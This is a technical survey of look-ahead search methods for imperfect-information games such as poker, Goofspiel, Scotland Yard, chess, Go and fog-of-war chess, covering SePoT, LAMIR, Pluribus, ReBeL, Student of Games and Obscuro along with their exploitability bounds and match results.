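Folding, calling and raising are natural options for biasing a poker strategy, but other games have no such obvious list. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) introduces SePoT, a method that finds the options during training. SePoT works alongside Regularised Nash Dynamics (RNaD), which uses self-play to train a neural network that chooses actions. This network serves as the blueprint. Each training step shifts its strategy slightly, and SePoT groups these shifts into a few typical directions. Moving the blueprint in each direction gives one option. A second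 network learns the value of each option from the same training games.

The first network alone can make obvious mistakes. In one late position in a small game of Battleships, only five squares were worth shooting at, but after three days of training the network chose them less than 45% of the time. Adding search raised the average result in all six games tested. The gain was 0.42 points a game in Battleships on a seven-by-seven board but less than 0.04 in Goofspiel, where most subgames were too large to search. In Leduc hold'em and five-card Goofspiel, which are small enough for exploitability to be measured, search never made the strategy more exploitable and sometimes made it less so.

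SePoT also links the two kinds of leaf value. If the opponent always picks the best option against the current hand probabilities, the result is a value for a public belief state. A program could use such values to train a DeepStack-style network without solving any subgames first, though their accuracy would depend on the blueprint and the options.

A later program, LAMIR, doesn't need the rules of the game during play. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, trained it to predict how the game continues and to merge similar information sets, which limits how many each public state contains. At the depth limit, each player chooses one of $T$ options, so a leaf has $T^2$ values.

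LAMIR won 54% to 80% of games against separately trained RNaD networks in Goofspiel with 10, 13 or 15 cards, where a single public state can contain more than $10^{18}$ possibilities. In two small games, it was less exploitable than RNaD when it could keep enough information sets separate. LAMIR is not designed for games with chance events, which rules out poker. Merging information sets can also make a player forget what they knew, so CFR's guarantee may not hold in games such as Stratego.

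### Pluribus: six players

Multi-valued states made search practical in six-player no-limit hold'em, where solving to the end of the hand usually takes too much computation early on. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, whose blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute. At each leaf of the search, every player still in the hand simultaneously chooses one of four strategies. These are the blueprint and three copies of it, biased towards folding, calling and raising respectively. Each copy multiplies the probability of its favoured action by five, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

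In Modicum, only the opponent could choose a strategy at the depth limit, and the searcher had to follow the blueprint from there. This gave the opponent an advantage and made Modicum play too defensively. Letting the searcher choose as well gives a better balance. Both approaches are sound in theory for two-player zero-sum games.

Pluribus uses unsafe solving but always restarts the search from the beginning of the current betting round. The search holds fixed the actions Pluribus has already taken with its actual hand, but lets the opponents' strategies change throughout the round. This makes Pluribus rely less on assumptions about how the opponents have played.

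Thirteen professionals, each with more than \$1 million in career winnings, took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25, after using AIVAT to reduce variance. The one-sided p-value was 0.028, but a two-sided 95% confidence interval would just include zero. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost 32 mbb/g on average, with a standard error of 15.

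These results are evidence of strong play, but not that the strategies are close to equilibrium. With six players, the two-player guarantees for CFR and for equilibrium play no longer hold, though CFR still eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative. Until recently, there was also no proof for independent players that re-solving a subgame would not make the overall strategies easier to exploit.

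### A safety check for more than two players

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved a conditional version of this guarantee. They measure the best-response gap, the most any one player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The two-player proof fails with more than two players because one opponent's loss can be another's gain. Suppose a new strategy moves a chip from one opponent to another. The searcher's payoff doesn't change, but if the first opponent could avoid the loss by playing differently, the gap rises by a chip.

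Li and Huang's bound applies when one player changes strategy inside a subgame:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{new}}\le\text{Gap}_{\text{blueprint}}+A+\varepsilon+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

- $A$ is how much the searcher could gain in the subgame if the opponents kept to the blueprint.
- $\varepsilon$ is how much of that possible gain the new strategy misses.
- $M_q$ is how much opponent $q$ could gain over their blueprint values by playing a best response in the subgame.
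- $\Theta$ limits how much the players' total payoff can change. It is zero in poker if the house takes no fee.

The program calculates a tighter version of this bound after each search and keeps the blueprint if the possible increase is too large. Li and Huang tested this on three-player poker, counting an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. With the standard resolving gadget, 29% of updates in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc hold'em were harmful. The check rejected all of these and accepted 41% of all updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. When it allowed no increase, it accepted none in Kuhn and 47% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds and the search took 170 minutes.

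This guarantee is weaker than the two-player one. A small gap means that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't protect the searcher if the opponents play differently. The gap can also rise without harming the searcher, for example when the new strategy starts to punish an opponent's mistake and that opponent has more to gain by correcting it.

The theorem also requires a search to the end of the game. With multi-valued states, the opponent's best response may not be among the listed options, so the check could underestimate how much the opponent can gain. The theorem therefore does not cover Pluribus's depth-limited searches, and Li and Huang name this as the main open problem.

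## ReBeL: learning leaf values by self-play

DeepStack and Supremus learn their leaf values from randomly generated situations, which their designers had to find ways to make realistic. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) compares this random generation to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. The paper's program, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), plays against itself and takes its training situations from its own searches.

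ReBeL also uses less poker knowledge than earlier programs. It never groups hands, even those that differ only by a swap of suits, and a single value network covers every betting round. Its main built-in poker knowledge is a short list of sensible bet sizes.

### Turning hidden cards into public probabilities

ReBeL is modelled on AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by combining self-play with search. AlphaZero relies on every position having a single value, but in poker only public belief states have one. Brown and colleagues explain why with an imaginary referee.

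Suppose each player receives one card from a deck of 52, but only the referee may look at the cards. On their turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so they can both update the probability of every card. Neither player has private information in this game, yet it is strategically identical to the original game if the players know each other's strategies.

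A position in the new game includes 104 probabilities, one for each card and player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each card and action. A program cannot try such moves one by one the way it can in chess, but CFR can search for good ones because finding an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game is a convex problem.

The network takes as input the probability of each possible hand for both players, which is 2,652 numbers in hold'em. The input grows with the number of possible hands, so Brown and colleagues consider the method impractical for games such as Recon Chess, where the players share very little information.

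### From one value to a value for every hand

A public belief state has one value for each player, but CFR needs a separate value for every hand. Brown and colleagues proved that the slope of the public belief state's value determines the hand values. They illustrate this with a game in which player 1 sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, and player 2 guesses which. Suppose player 2 wins a point from player 1 for a correct guess and loses a point for a wrong one.

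If the coin shows heads with probability $p$, player 1 averages $1-2p$ when player 2 guesses heads and $2p-1$ when player 2 guesses tails. Player 2 chooses the lower of the two, so the position is worth

$$V_1(p)=\min(1-2p,\;2p-1).$$

At $p=0.8$, player 2 guesses heads and the position is worth −0.6 to player 1. The line $1-2p$ extends to −1 at $p=1$, which is player 1's payoff with heads, and to +1 at $p=0$, which is the payoff with tails.

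The same thing happens with any number of hands. Against a fixed strategy for player 2, player 1's best payoff is an average of what each hand earns, weighted by the hand probabilities, so its graph is flat. Player 2's equilibrium strategy gives the flat surface that touches $V_1$ at the current probabilities. The value of information set $I$ in public belief state $\beta$ is the height of that surface at the point where player 1 certainly holds that hand:

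$$v_1(I\mid\beta)=V_1(\beta)+g_I.$$

Here $g_I$ is the slope of $V_1$ as the weight on $I$ increases and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the coin game at $p=0.8$, the slopes are −0.4 for heads and 1.6 for tails, which again give values of −1 and +1.

At $p=0.5$ the two lines cross, and every line between them also touches $V_1$ there, so the hands have several valid sets of values. An average of valid slopes is also a valid slope, which helps to justify training a network on a mixture of solutions. Kovařík and colleagues had found such training harmless in tests but could not prove it safe.

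ReBeL's network outputs the hand values directly. In principle, a network could instead learn only $V_1$, and the program could calculate the hand values from the slope of $V_1$.

### One training episode

Each episode is one hand of self-play:

1. Start from the deal, with every hand equally likely and a random amount of money for each player.
2. Build a game tree from the current public belief state to the end of the betting round.
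3. Choose one of the coming CFR iterations at random.
4. Run CFR, asking the network for new leaf values in every iteration.
5. At the chosen iteration, follow the current strategies down to a leaf and note its public belief state. To explore, one player acts at random 25% of the time.
6. After the last iteration, average each hand's value at the root over all iterations. Save these averages with the root's public belief state as a training example.
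7. Make the noted leaf the new root and return to step 2, unless the hand is over.

At first the network's outputs are random, so most of the examples are wrong. But in the last betting round the search reaches the end of the hand and doesn't need the network, so those examples are good from the start. Once the network has learned from them, searches that stop just before the last round also produce good examples, and the same process then improves the examples from earlier rounds. ReBeL's network has to learn six layers of values this way, compared with three for DeepStack, so errors have more chances to build up.

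The random choice in step 3 lets the network train on many hand probabilities that arise during a search but would never appear if ReBeL used only leaves from the final strategy. Only one player explores, because a leaf that is reached only if both players make mistakes doesn't affect either player's best strategy.

Brown and colleagues proved that this procedure eventually gives an error of at most $C/\sqrt T$ for every public belief state that can occur in play, where $T$ is the number of CFR iterations in each search and $C$ depends on the game. The proof replaces the network with a perfect memory that returns the latest value saved for each state. It therefore shows that self-play visits the right states, but not that a real network will learn their values accurately.

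For hold'em, ReBeL also trains a second network to predict the solutions. Starting CFR from these predictions is equivalent to running about 15 iterations. Generating the data took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each. The value network trained on about 4.5 billion examples, drawn repeatedly from a store of the latest 12 million, whereas DeepStack's main networks used 11 million situations in total. *RL-CFR* (2024) uses the same training loop and exploration rate as ReBeL, but applies reinforcement learning to choose the bet sizes in the tree.

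### Playing without a gadget game

In training, ReBeL controls both players, so it can compute the probability of every hand. Against a real opponent, it has to assume how the opponent has played so far. Libratus and DeepStack use gadget games to protect against wrong assumptions, but ReBeL plays the strategy from a randomly chosen iteration of its search.

Suppose ReBeL is player 2 in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ and player 1 has secretly moved. If CFR estimated player 1's mix as 40.01% Rock, 39.99% Paper and 20% Scissors, unsafe solving would always reply with Paper, and player 1 could exploit that by playing Scissors.

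ReBeL picks a random CFR iteration and assumes that player 1 used the strategy from that iteration. In the earlier example of this game, player 2's best replies in the first three iterations were Rock, Scissors and Paper. A program that picks one of those iterations at random plays each move a third of the time. With more iterations, the frequencies approach the equilibrium mix. ReBeL's pick may make it certain to play Rock in a particular round, but the opponent cannot tell which iteration it picked.

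This works because playing the strategy from a random iteration is equivalent, on average, to playing CFR's average strategy. Brown and colleagues extend the argument backwards from the end of the game, one search at a time. If every leaf value is within $\delta$ of correct, the steps of their proof show that neither player can gain more than

$$k_1\delta+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

by changing strategy, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. DeepStack's bound has the same form. The published theorem also multiplies the second term by $\delta$, but this looks like a slip, because CFR leaves some error after a finite number of iterations even when the leaf values are exact.

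The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the whole algorithm, as long as they don't know its random choices. It requires the program to run the same search as in training, without the exploration, and the network to be accurate at every leaf that can arise. Nobody has measured $\delta$ for hold'em. The guarantee also covers only the game that the program searches. ReBeL considers only a few bet sizes, although it adds any unexpected bet by the opponent to its tree.

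Strategies from early iterations can be very poor, so ReBeL picks iteration $t$ with probability proportional to $t$, the same weighting it uses for its average strategy.

### An unproven change to the search

The version of ReBeL that played the main poker matches used a modified search that has no convergence proof. The standard search computes the hand probabilities at each leaf from the current strategies, which may keep swinging from one iteration to the next. The modified search computes them from the average strategies, which settle, so the network has to be accurate over a smaller range of probabilities.

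CFR still needs leaf values for the current strategies, so ReBeL estimates them from the network's values for two successive average strategies. At iteration $t$, it multiplies the latest values by $t$ and subtracts $t-1$ times the previous values. The same calculation recovers the tenth number in a list from the averages of the first ten and the first nine. The estimate is exact only if play beyond the leaf stays the same between iterations, which it generally doesn't.

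Brown and colleagues also devised a version with a proof. In tests with exact leaf values, it did worse than the standard search, while the unproven version did better. They then trained a hold'em program with the standard search and otherwise identical settings. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 6 mbb/g, whereas the program with the modified search won by 9 ± 8 mbb/g. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

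### Exploitability in liar's dice and turn endgame hold'em

In liar's dice, both players roll their dice in secret, then take turns making higher and higher bids on how many dice show a particular face, until one challenges the other's bid. Brown and colleagues compared ReBeL with ordinary CFR on four small versions of the game. Both used 1,024 iterations, but ReBeL searched only two moves ahead. The table gives exploitability, averaged over the two players.

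| Dice per player | Faces per die | CFR on the whole game | ReBeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's strategies were about ten times as exploitable as those from full CFR, though still close to equilibrium. Its true exploitability may be slightly lower than the table shows, because Brown and colleagues had to estimate its average strategy from 1,024 runs. These versions used the standard search, which does have a proof.

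Turn endgame hold'em is much larger, with about $2\times10^{11}$ information sets. The players automatically check or call in the first two betting rounds, so their decisions begin on the turn. ReBeL trained on the full game, with varying cards, stacks and bet sizes. To make exploitability practical to compute, Brown and colleagues measured it for one set of four shared cards with fixed stacks and bets. ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole endgame. They say leading poker programs typically run 100 to 1,000 iterations.

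In this test, a network trained on completely random situations learned nothing useful, which shows that ReBeL needs self-play. The result doesn't show that DeepStack's training method fails, because DeepStack generated more realistic situations and simplified its network's input by clustering hands.

### Matches in the full game

The next table gives ReBeL's winnings in no-limit hold'em in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

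| Opponent | ReBeL's winnings |
|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 10 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 8 |
| Dong Kim | 165 ± 135 |
| Local best response | 881 ± 184 |

Dong Kim had lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus. He played 7,500 hands against ReBeL from home, sometimes up to four games at once, and was paid \$0.75 to \$2 a hand depending on the result. The figure in the table uses AIVAT. Without it, ReBeL won 358 ± 368 mbb/g, which is not statistically significant.

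ReBeL did clearly better than Modicum against Slumbot, but about the same against Baby Tartanian8. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by a much larger margin than either did. Kim's results against ReBeL and Libratus are too uncertain to show which of those two is stronger.

Local best response had to call in the first two rounds, after which it could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. It lost more to ReBeL than to DeepStack, but nobody has measured ReBeL's exploitability in the full game.

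ReBeL averaged less than two seconds a hand and never took more than five seconds on a decision. It can also handle any stack or bet size, which would make it useful for cheating online. Partly for that reason, Brown and colleagues published their code for liar's dice but not for poker.

### Cheaper training and smaller searches

In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) combine several methods that reduce the computation this kind of program needs. They trained their leaf network with TurboReBeL, another of their 2026 methods. The title of the TurboReBeL paper gives a 250-fold speedup in belief learning. If that factor applied to ReBeL's original hold'em run, three graphics processors could generate the data in the time that 720 took.

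Their earlier method EVPA, presented at ICLR 2025, makes each search smaller. Before CFR starts, several networks estimate an upper and a lower limit for the value of each action. If raising is worth at most 0.5 big blinds and calling is worth at least 1, for example, the program removes raising from the tree. This is safe only if the true values lie within the estimated limits. EVPA also groups similar hands. Li and Huang report that EVPA reduces the computation needed for search by up to two orders of magnitude.

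EVPA groups hands by their estimated values at many points in the tree, not just by their chance of winning. Suppose three of the shared cards are hearts and a player holds the ace of hearts with a low spade. The hand is weak but good for bluffing, because the opponent cannot have the best flush. Hands with a similar chance of winning but no such card should be played differently.

EVPA's estimates come from networks trained on billions of samples. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, get similar information from a short run of CFR on the ungrouped game. After ten iterations, the ranking of hands by value was almost the same as after 50,000, though the strategies were still far from equilibrium.

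They tested this on river endgames with 200 groups of hands. Grouping hands by chance of winning gave an exploitability of 0.19% of the pot, while their method gave 0.20% after ten preliminary iterations and 0.14% after 500. Their method helped much more in a variant with two separate sets of shared cards, where no single ranking captures a hand's strength.

### Parallel CFR

Parallel CFR, which Li and Huang introduced in May 2026, speeds up each iteration by dividing it into seven stages:

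1. Work down the tree, multiplying each hand's probability by how often the player takes each action with it.
2. At each node, add up the probabilities for all hands and for the hands containing each card, and prepare the network's input.
3. For each hand, calculate the total probability of the opposing hands that share no card with it.
4. Calculate the payoffs wherever the players compare cards.
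5. Evaluate all the leaves together on a graphics processor, while the main processor works on stages 3 and 4.
6. Pass the values back up the tree.
7. Update the regrets.

Stage 3 is fast because it uses the totals from stage 2 instead of checking every pair of hands. For a hand with cards $a$ and $b$, the program takes the total probability of all opposing hands, subtracts the probabilities of those containing $a$ and those containing $b$, then adds back the probability of the hand containing both, which it has subtracted twice.

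On an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine, an iteration took 54 milliseconds on the flop, 52 on the turn and 47 on the river. Iterations ran 3.3 to 3.4 times faster with five processor threads than with one. At this speed, the program can complete about 100 iterations in five seconds.

The tree has 1.08 billion histories and 2.0 million information sets, but only 853 nodes if we ignore the private cards. On the flop, one player can hold any of 1,176 hands, which leaves 1,081 possible hands for the other. Multiplying 1,176, 1,081 and 853 gives the number of histories. The program handles each player's hands separately, so it runs without visiting each history individually. The timings also include EVPA's pruning, which may remove part of the tree before the first iteration.

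Li and Huang compared Parallel CFR with PokerRL, an open-source solver, on a river subgame with 93 such nodes. They turned off pruning and grouping and solved to the end of the hand, so that both programs worked on the same game. In the same time, Parallel CFR reached about one seventh of PokerRL's exploitability, with both discounted CFR and predictive CFR+.

They call their solver the fastest known, but they did not test it against Supremus, which takes about 0.8 milliseconds per iteration on the flop. Supremus may use a much smaller tree, so the two times are not directly comparable.

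### Solver speed and playing strength

A faster solver reduces only one source of error. Running ten times as many iterations cuts the $k_2/\sqrt T$ term in ReBeL's bound to about a third, but it doesn't reduce errors in the leaf values or any losses from leaving out bet sizes. Li and Huang played no matches with Parallel CFR, so its effect on playing strength is unknown.

GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that poker players use for study, has the highest published win rate against Slumbot as of 2026. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that makes the program, report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that it won 194 mbb/g over 150,000 hands in 2022. Like ReBeL, the program learned by self-play and solves for a strategy during play.

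| Program | Winnings against Slumbot (mbb/g ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 |
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 194 ± 41 |

Provost and colleagues do not define the ± for the Slumbot match, but it is about the size expected of a standard error over that many hands. The difference between GTO Wizard AI and Supremus is well within the uncertainty, and the programs may not all have played the same version of Slumbot. Slumbot's card abstraction also gives it large weaknesses, so a program could win more by exploiting them more often without being closer to equilibrium. Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI's exploitability as close to zero but give no measurement.

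They also tested general-purpose language models against GTO Wizard AI over 5,000 hands each. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 ± 30 mbb/g after AIVAT, slightly less than Slumbot had lost. However, a near-equilibrium opponent doesn't penalise a player for choosing good actions too often or too rarely, just as it doesn't penalise always playing Rock. When facing a raise before the flop, GPT-5.3 reraised with only its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to its reraises.

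## Student of Games: one search for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard

ReBeL searches every line of play to the same point, usually the end of the betting round. That works in poker, where rounds are short. In chess or Go, such a search would spend most of its time on bad moves, so AlphaZero extends only the promising lines. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) combines this selective search with CFR. The program, SoG, uses the same algorithm for chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard, but is trained separately for each.

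### Growing-tree CFR

SoG's search, growing-tree CFR (GT-CFR), starts with a tree containing the current public belief state and the public states one move ahead. It then alternates between updating strategies and adding to the tree.

Student of Games updates strategies by running CFR on the tree it has built so far. As in DeepStack, a network supplies a counterfactual value at each leaf for every information set of both players. As in CFR+, the updates keep cumulative regrets from falling below zero and use a weighted average of the strategies, but they change both players' strategies at the same time instead of alternating.

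To decide where to add nodes, GT-CFR simulates play. It draws a complete position, including the hidden information, from the current probabilities at the root, then samples actions from an average of two strategies until it reaches a public state outside the tree. One is CFR's average strategy so far, which steers the simulation towards states that good play is likely to reach. The other comes from PUCT, a rule AlphaZero also uses, which favours actions that have high estimated values or that the search has rarely tried. PUCT requires an initial estimate of which actions are good, so the network also outputs a strategy for each information set of the player to move.

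In games with hidden information, GT-CFR expands its search tree with every action available at the point it has reached, because the best strategy may mix several of them. In chess and Go, one good move is enough, so GT-CFR adds only the network's top suggestion.

Kuhn poker is small enough to show how the tree grows. Player 1 passes or bets, and either action leads to a decision for player 2. Suppose player 1 passes in the first simulation, and in the second, player 1 passes and player 2 bets.

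| Stage | Lines with exact payoffs | Lines that end in a network estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Pass; bet |
| After the first expansion | Pass–pass | Pass–bet; bet |
| After the second expansion | Pass–pass; pass–bet–fold; pass–bet–call | Bet |

Simulations could easily take this route, because one of player 1's equilibrium strategies never bets. After two expansions, the search reaches the end of the hand whenever player 1 passes, but still uses an estimate if player 1 bets. A search with a fixed limit of two moves would instead include both of player 2's replies to a bet and use an estimate after pass–bet.

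Before the second expansion, the network's estimate for pass–bet must account for how player 1 will answer the bet. Afterwards, CFR computes that answer from the actual payoffs. If the network had overrated the position, the estimated value of passing falls, and player 1 bets more often in later simulations. A third expansion would complete the tree.

In larger games, the search stops after a set number of simulations. Schmid and colleagues balanced CFR updates and expansions differently for each game. In poker, SoG makes ten expansions and runs 100 CFR updates before each one. In Scotland Yard, it makes 400 expansions with one update each. For the chess and Go matches, it added ten simulations between updates and ran up to 60,000 simulations per move.

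### Carrying a search over to the next move

Like DeepStack, SoG re-solves the game at each of its turns, using a resolving gadget to stay consistent with its earlier play. DeepStack can always find the values it needs in its previous search, because hold'em players act in turn and see each other's actions, but SoG's previous search tree may not include the position the players reached.

In that case, SoG goes back to the closest earlier public state in the old tree, where it has the values and probabilities for the gadget. It builds a single branch from there to the current position and treats the alternatives along the way as leaves. It then grows the tree only below the current position.

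SoG takes an equally weighted average of the gadget's probabilities for the opponent's information sets and those from its previous search. Schmid and colleagues did this because it improved results, as a similar step had in DeepStack.

Unlike ReBeL, SoG can search longer in play than in training without losing its guarantee, which matters in chess and Go. It trained with 400 simulations per search in both games.

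### How searches become training data

ReBeL trains on the public belief state at the root of each self-play search, while SoG also learns from the leaves. During self-play, SoG saves some of the public belief states that its searches sent to the network. A separate process then runs a new GT-CFR search from each saved state, and the network learns to predict the resulting counterfactual values.

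Those new searches send their own leaves to the network. SoG saves each of these leaves for solving with a low probability, typically 10% or 20%, so that they don't crowd out the states from actual games. The network therefore learns about positions that self-play rarely reaches but that a search still has to evaluate.

The games provide two more kinds of training data. At each position reached in play, the search produces a strategy for every information set in that public state, and the network learns to predict that strategy. The game's final result is the second kind, used as a value target for the positions that led to it.

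As in ReBeL, accurate values spread backwards from the end of the game. Schmid and colleagues argue that the values eventually become optimal if a perfect memory replaces the network, but such a memory could need exponential storage.

### The bound on exploitability

Suppose SoG searches once at the start of a game and re-solves $D$ more times, with $T$ iterations of GT-CFR in each search. Schmid and colleagues proved that

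$$\mathcal{E}\le(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon+NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the leaf values, $F$ is the largest number of leaves in a search tree, and $N$ is the largest number of information sets at decisions inside the tree. $A$ is the largest number of actions at any decision, and $U$ is the largest possible difference in counterfactual values between two strategies.

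As in the bounds for DeepStack and ReBeL, more iterations reduce only the second term. Both terms grow linearly with the number of searches. If a player searches 24 times in a game, $D=23$ and the bound multiplies the errors from a single search by 117.

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games. It assumes that the value error stays within $\varepsilon$ at every leaf and that the search never removes a public state from the tree. For the guarantee to hold after a finite number of iterations, the search must also add every action. In chess and Go, where SoG adds one action at a time, the search is guaranteed to find the best move only once it has filled out the whole tree.

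Starting with a small tree doesn't weaken the bound. In each iteration, a public state is either a leaf, where the network may be wrong, or a decision inside the tree, where CFR may have regret, and the proof adds the network's errors to CFR's regrets. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the bound gets looser as the tree grows, because a larger tree has more leaves and more decisions. The evidence that larger searches play better comes from experiments, not from the bound.

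### Exploitability in two small games

Schmid and colleagues measured exploitability in Leduc hold'em and in Scotland Yard on a small map called "glasses". SoG has no single fixed strategy to test, because each search depends on earlier searches and on random choices. So they ran the search at every public state, working forward from the start of the game, and combined the results into one complete strategy. They did this with 50 random seeds and reported the lowest, average and highest exploitability.

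For each game, they tested networks from different stages of one training run, which used 100 expansions per search. Exploitability fell quickly as training continued. With the same network, using more simulations during play reduced it further. Both results fit the theorem, since training reduces $\varepsilon$ and a longer search increases $T$. The standard reinforcement learning methods they trained by self-play did not reliably converge.

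### Scotland Yard

In Scotland Yard, one player moves a fugitive, Mr X, around a map of London, while the other controls a team of detectives. The detectives see Mr X's location only in certain rounds, but they always see whether he travels by taxi, bus or underground. They win if they catch him within 24 rounds. The detectives have to plan several moves ahead for many possible locations, and Mr X has to consider where they think he might be.

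The best earlier program, PimBot, samples possible positions and searches from them, using rules of thumb written for Scotland Yard. This kind of search is not guaranteed to approach optimal play, because it can plan a different move for each hidden position, while a player must choose one move without knowing which position is real. PimBot won 34 of 50 games against the Nintendo DS version of Scotland Yard.

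SoG trained for up to 17 million steps and played 2,000 games against PimBot at each of several search lengths, taking each role in half of them. It won 55% of the games even when PimBot used 10 million simulations per search and SoG used 400. With 2,000 games, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points. PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million, so searching more would probably not have closed the gap.

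### No-limit hold'em

In hold'em, SoG considers only four or five actions at a time, with randomly varied bet sizes. It beat the 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands, after AIVAT variance reduction. Schmid and colleagues describe the ±3 as a 95% confidence interval in the text but as a standard error in their results table. The win is statistically significant either way, but it is much smaller than those of ReBeL and Supremus, which may have played a different version of Slumbot.

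Local best response, limited to folding and calling, lost 434 mbb/g to SoG, about as much as it had lost to DeepStack.

### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Schmid and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero with its original settings and gave SoG a similar amount of computing power. They held a separate tournament for chess and for Go, in which every pair of programs played 200 games. The table gives Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. The ratings are set so that Stockfish at a weak setting scores zero in chess and GNU Go scores zero in Go.

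| Simulations per move | AlphaZero, chess | SoG, chess | AlphaZero, Go | SoG, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 455 | 268 | 2,875 | 1,902 |
| 16,000 | – | – | 3,139 | 1,970 |
| 60,000 | 592 | 420 | – | – |

In chess, SoG's best rating was slightly above the 382 of Stockfish 8 with four processor threads and one second per move. Stockfish's rating rose to 530 with 16 threads and four seconds per move. SoG's rating at 60,000 simulations implies an expected score of about 27% against AlphaZero.

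The gap in Go is much larger. SoG with 16,000 simulations won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000. Doubling the simulations from 8,000 to 16,000 raised AlphaZero's rating by 264 points but SoG's by only 68. Even so, SoG was rated 1,101 points above Pachi, an earlier Go program, and Schmid and colleagues estimate that it plays like a top amateur or possibly a professional.

### The price of generality

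Schmid and colleagues suspect that SoG trails AlphaZero because CFR is a less efficient way to search when nothing is hidden, and call this "the price of SoG's generality". AlphaZero follows one path through its tree in each simulation, whereas CFR visits the whole tree in every update, so its total time grows with the square of the number of iterations. A comparison at equal numbers of simulations therefore probably understates AlphaZero's advantage at equal thinking time.

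Hidden information also increases the computation, because the network has to re-evaluate every leaf in each update. If a search gains one leaf per iteration, it needs about 80,000 evaluations over 400 iterations. In chess or Go, SoG can evaluate each position once and store the result, so it needs about 400 evaluations.

It is harder to tell how much generality weakens play in poker. Supremus won far more against Slumbot than SoG did, but its bet sizes, networks, training method and search all differ from SoG's, so the match results don't isolate that effect.

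### Listing every information set

SoG must list every information set consistent with the current public state. The network takes a probability and returns a value for each one, and CFR keeps a separate strategy for each. In hold'em the list is short, but a public state in the large Goofspiel games from the LAMIR tests can contain more than $10^{18}$ possibilities. Schmid and colleagues say that in some games the list can require too much computation to be practical.

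More computing time for each search doesn't solve this, because the program needs the list before it can run the first CFR update. Schmid and colleagues suggest training a model to generate a sample of possible positions and searching only from those. Kubicek and colleagues (2026) still describe building the complete subgame as often infeasible. The fog-of-war chess program Obscuro also uses a growing tree. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that this is a tree of individual histories because the players share so little public information.

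## Obscuro: fog-of-war chess, where possible positions are too many to list

In fog-of-war chess, also called dark chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* describes Obscuro, a program that beat the game's top-ranked human player in 2024. Student of Games needs a list of information sets that would be far too long in this game, so Obscuro searches only a small part of it.

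The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but the aim is to capture the enemy king. There is no check or checkmate, and players get no warning when their king is under attack. If something blocks a pawn, the pawn's owner knows the square is occupied but not by what. Players always know their legal moves.

### One player's list and the common-knowledge list

Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits its observations. Across 1,000 test games, the list averaged 17,264 positions. It often reaches a million, and it can in principle be much longer.

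Suppose both players advance all their pawns two squares, so that the two rows of pawns block each other, and then rearrange their other pieces behind them. Neither player can see past the enemy pawns. From White's point of view, Black's eight other pieces could be anywhere on 24 squares, with one bishop on a light square and one on a dark square. The number of arrangements is

$$12\times12\times\frac{22\times21\times20\times19\times18\times17}{2\times2}\approx1.9\times10^9.$$

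The first two factors place the bishops, and the division accounts for the identical knights and rooks. Black is equally uncertain about White's pieces, so the number of positions consistent with common knowledge is at least the square of this number, about $3.7\times10^{18}$. Two-player hold'em has at most 1.6 million corresponding pairs of hands.

A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, use a small game to show how few possibilities common knowledge can rule out. A referee picks a number from 1 to 100. Player 1 learns which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and so on contains it, or that it is 1 or 100. Player 2 learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on contains it.

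If the number is 50, player 1 knows that it is 50 or 51. If it were 51, player 2 would think it might be 52. If it were 52, player 1 would think it might be 53. Player 1 therefore has to consider that player 2 may think that player 1 may think the number is 53. The chain continues up to 100, and a similar one runs down to 1. So although each player has narrowed the number to two possibilities, their common knowledge rules out none of the 100.

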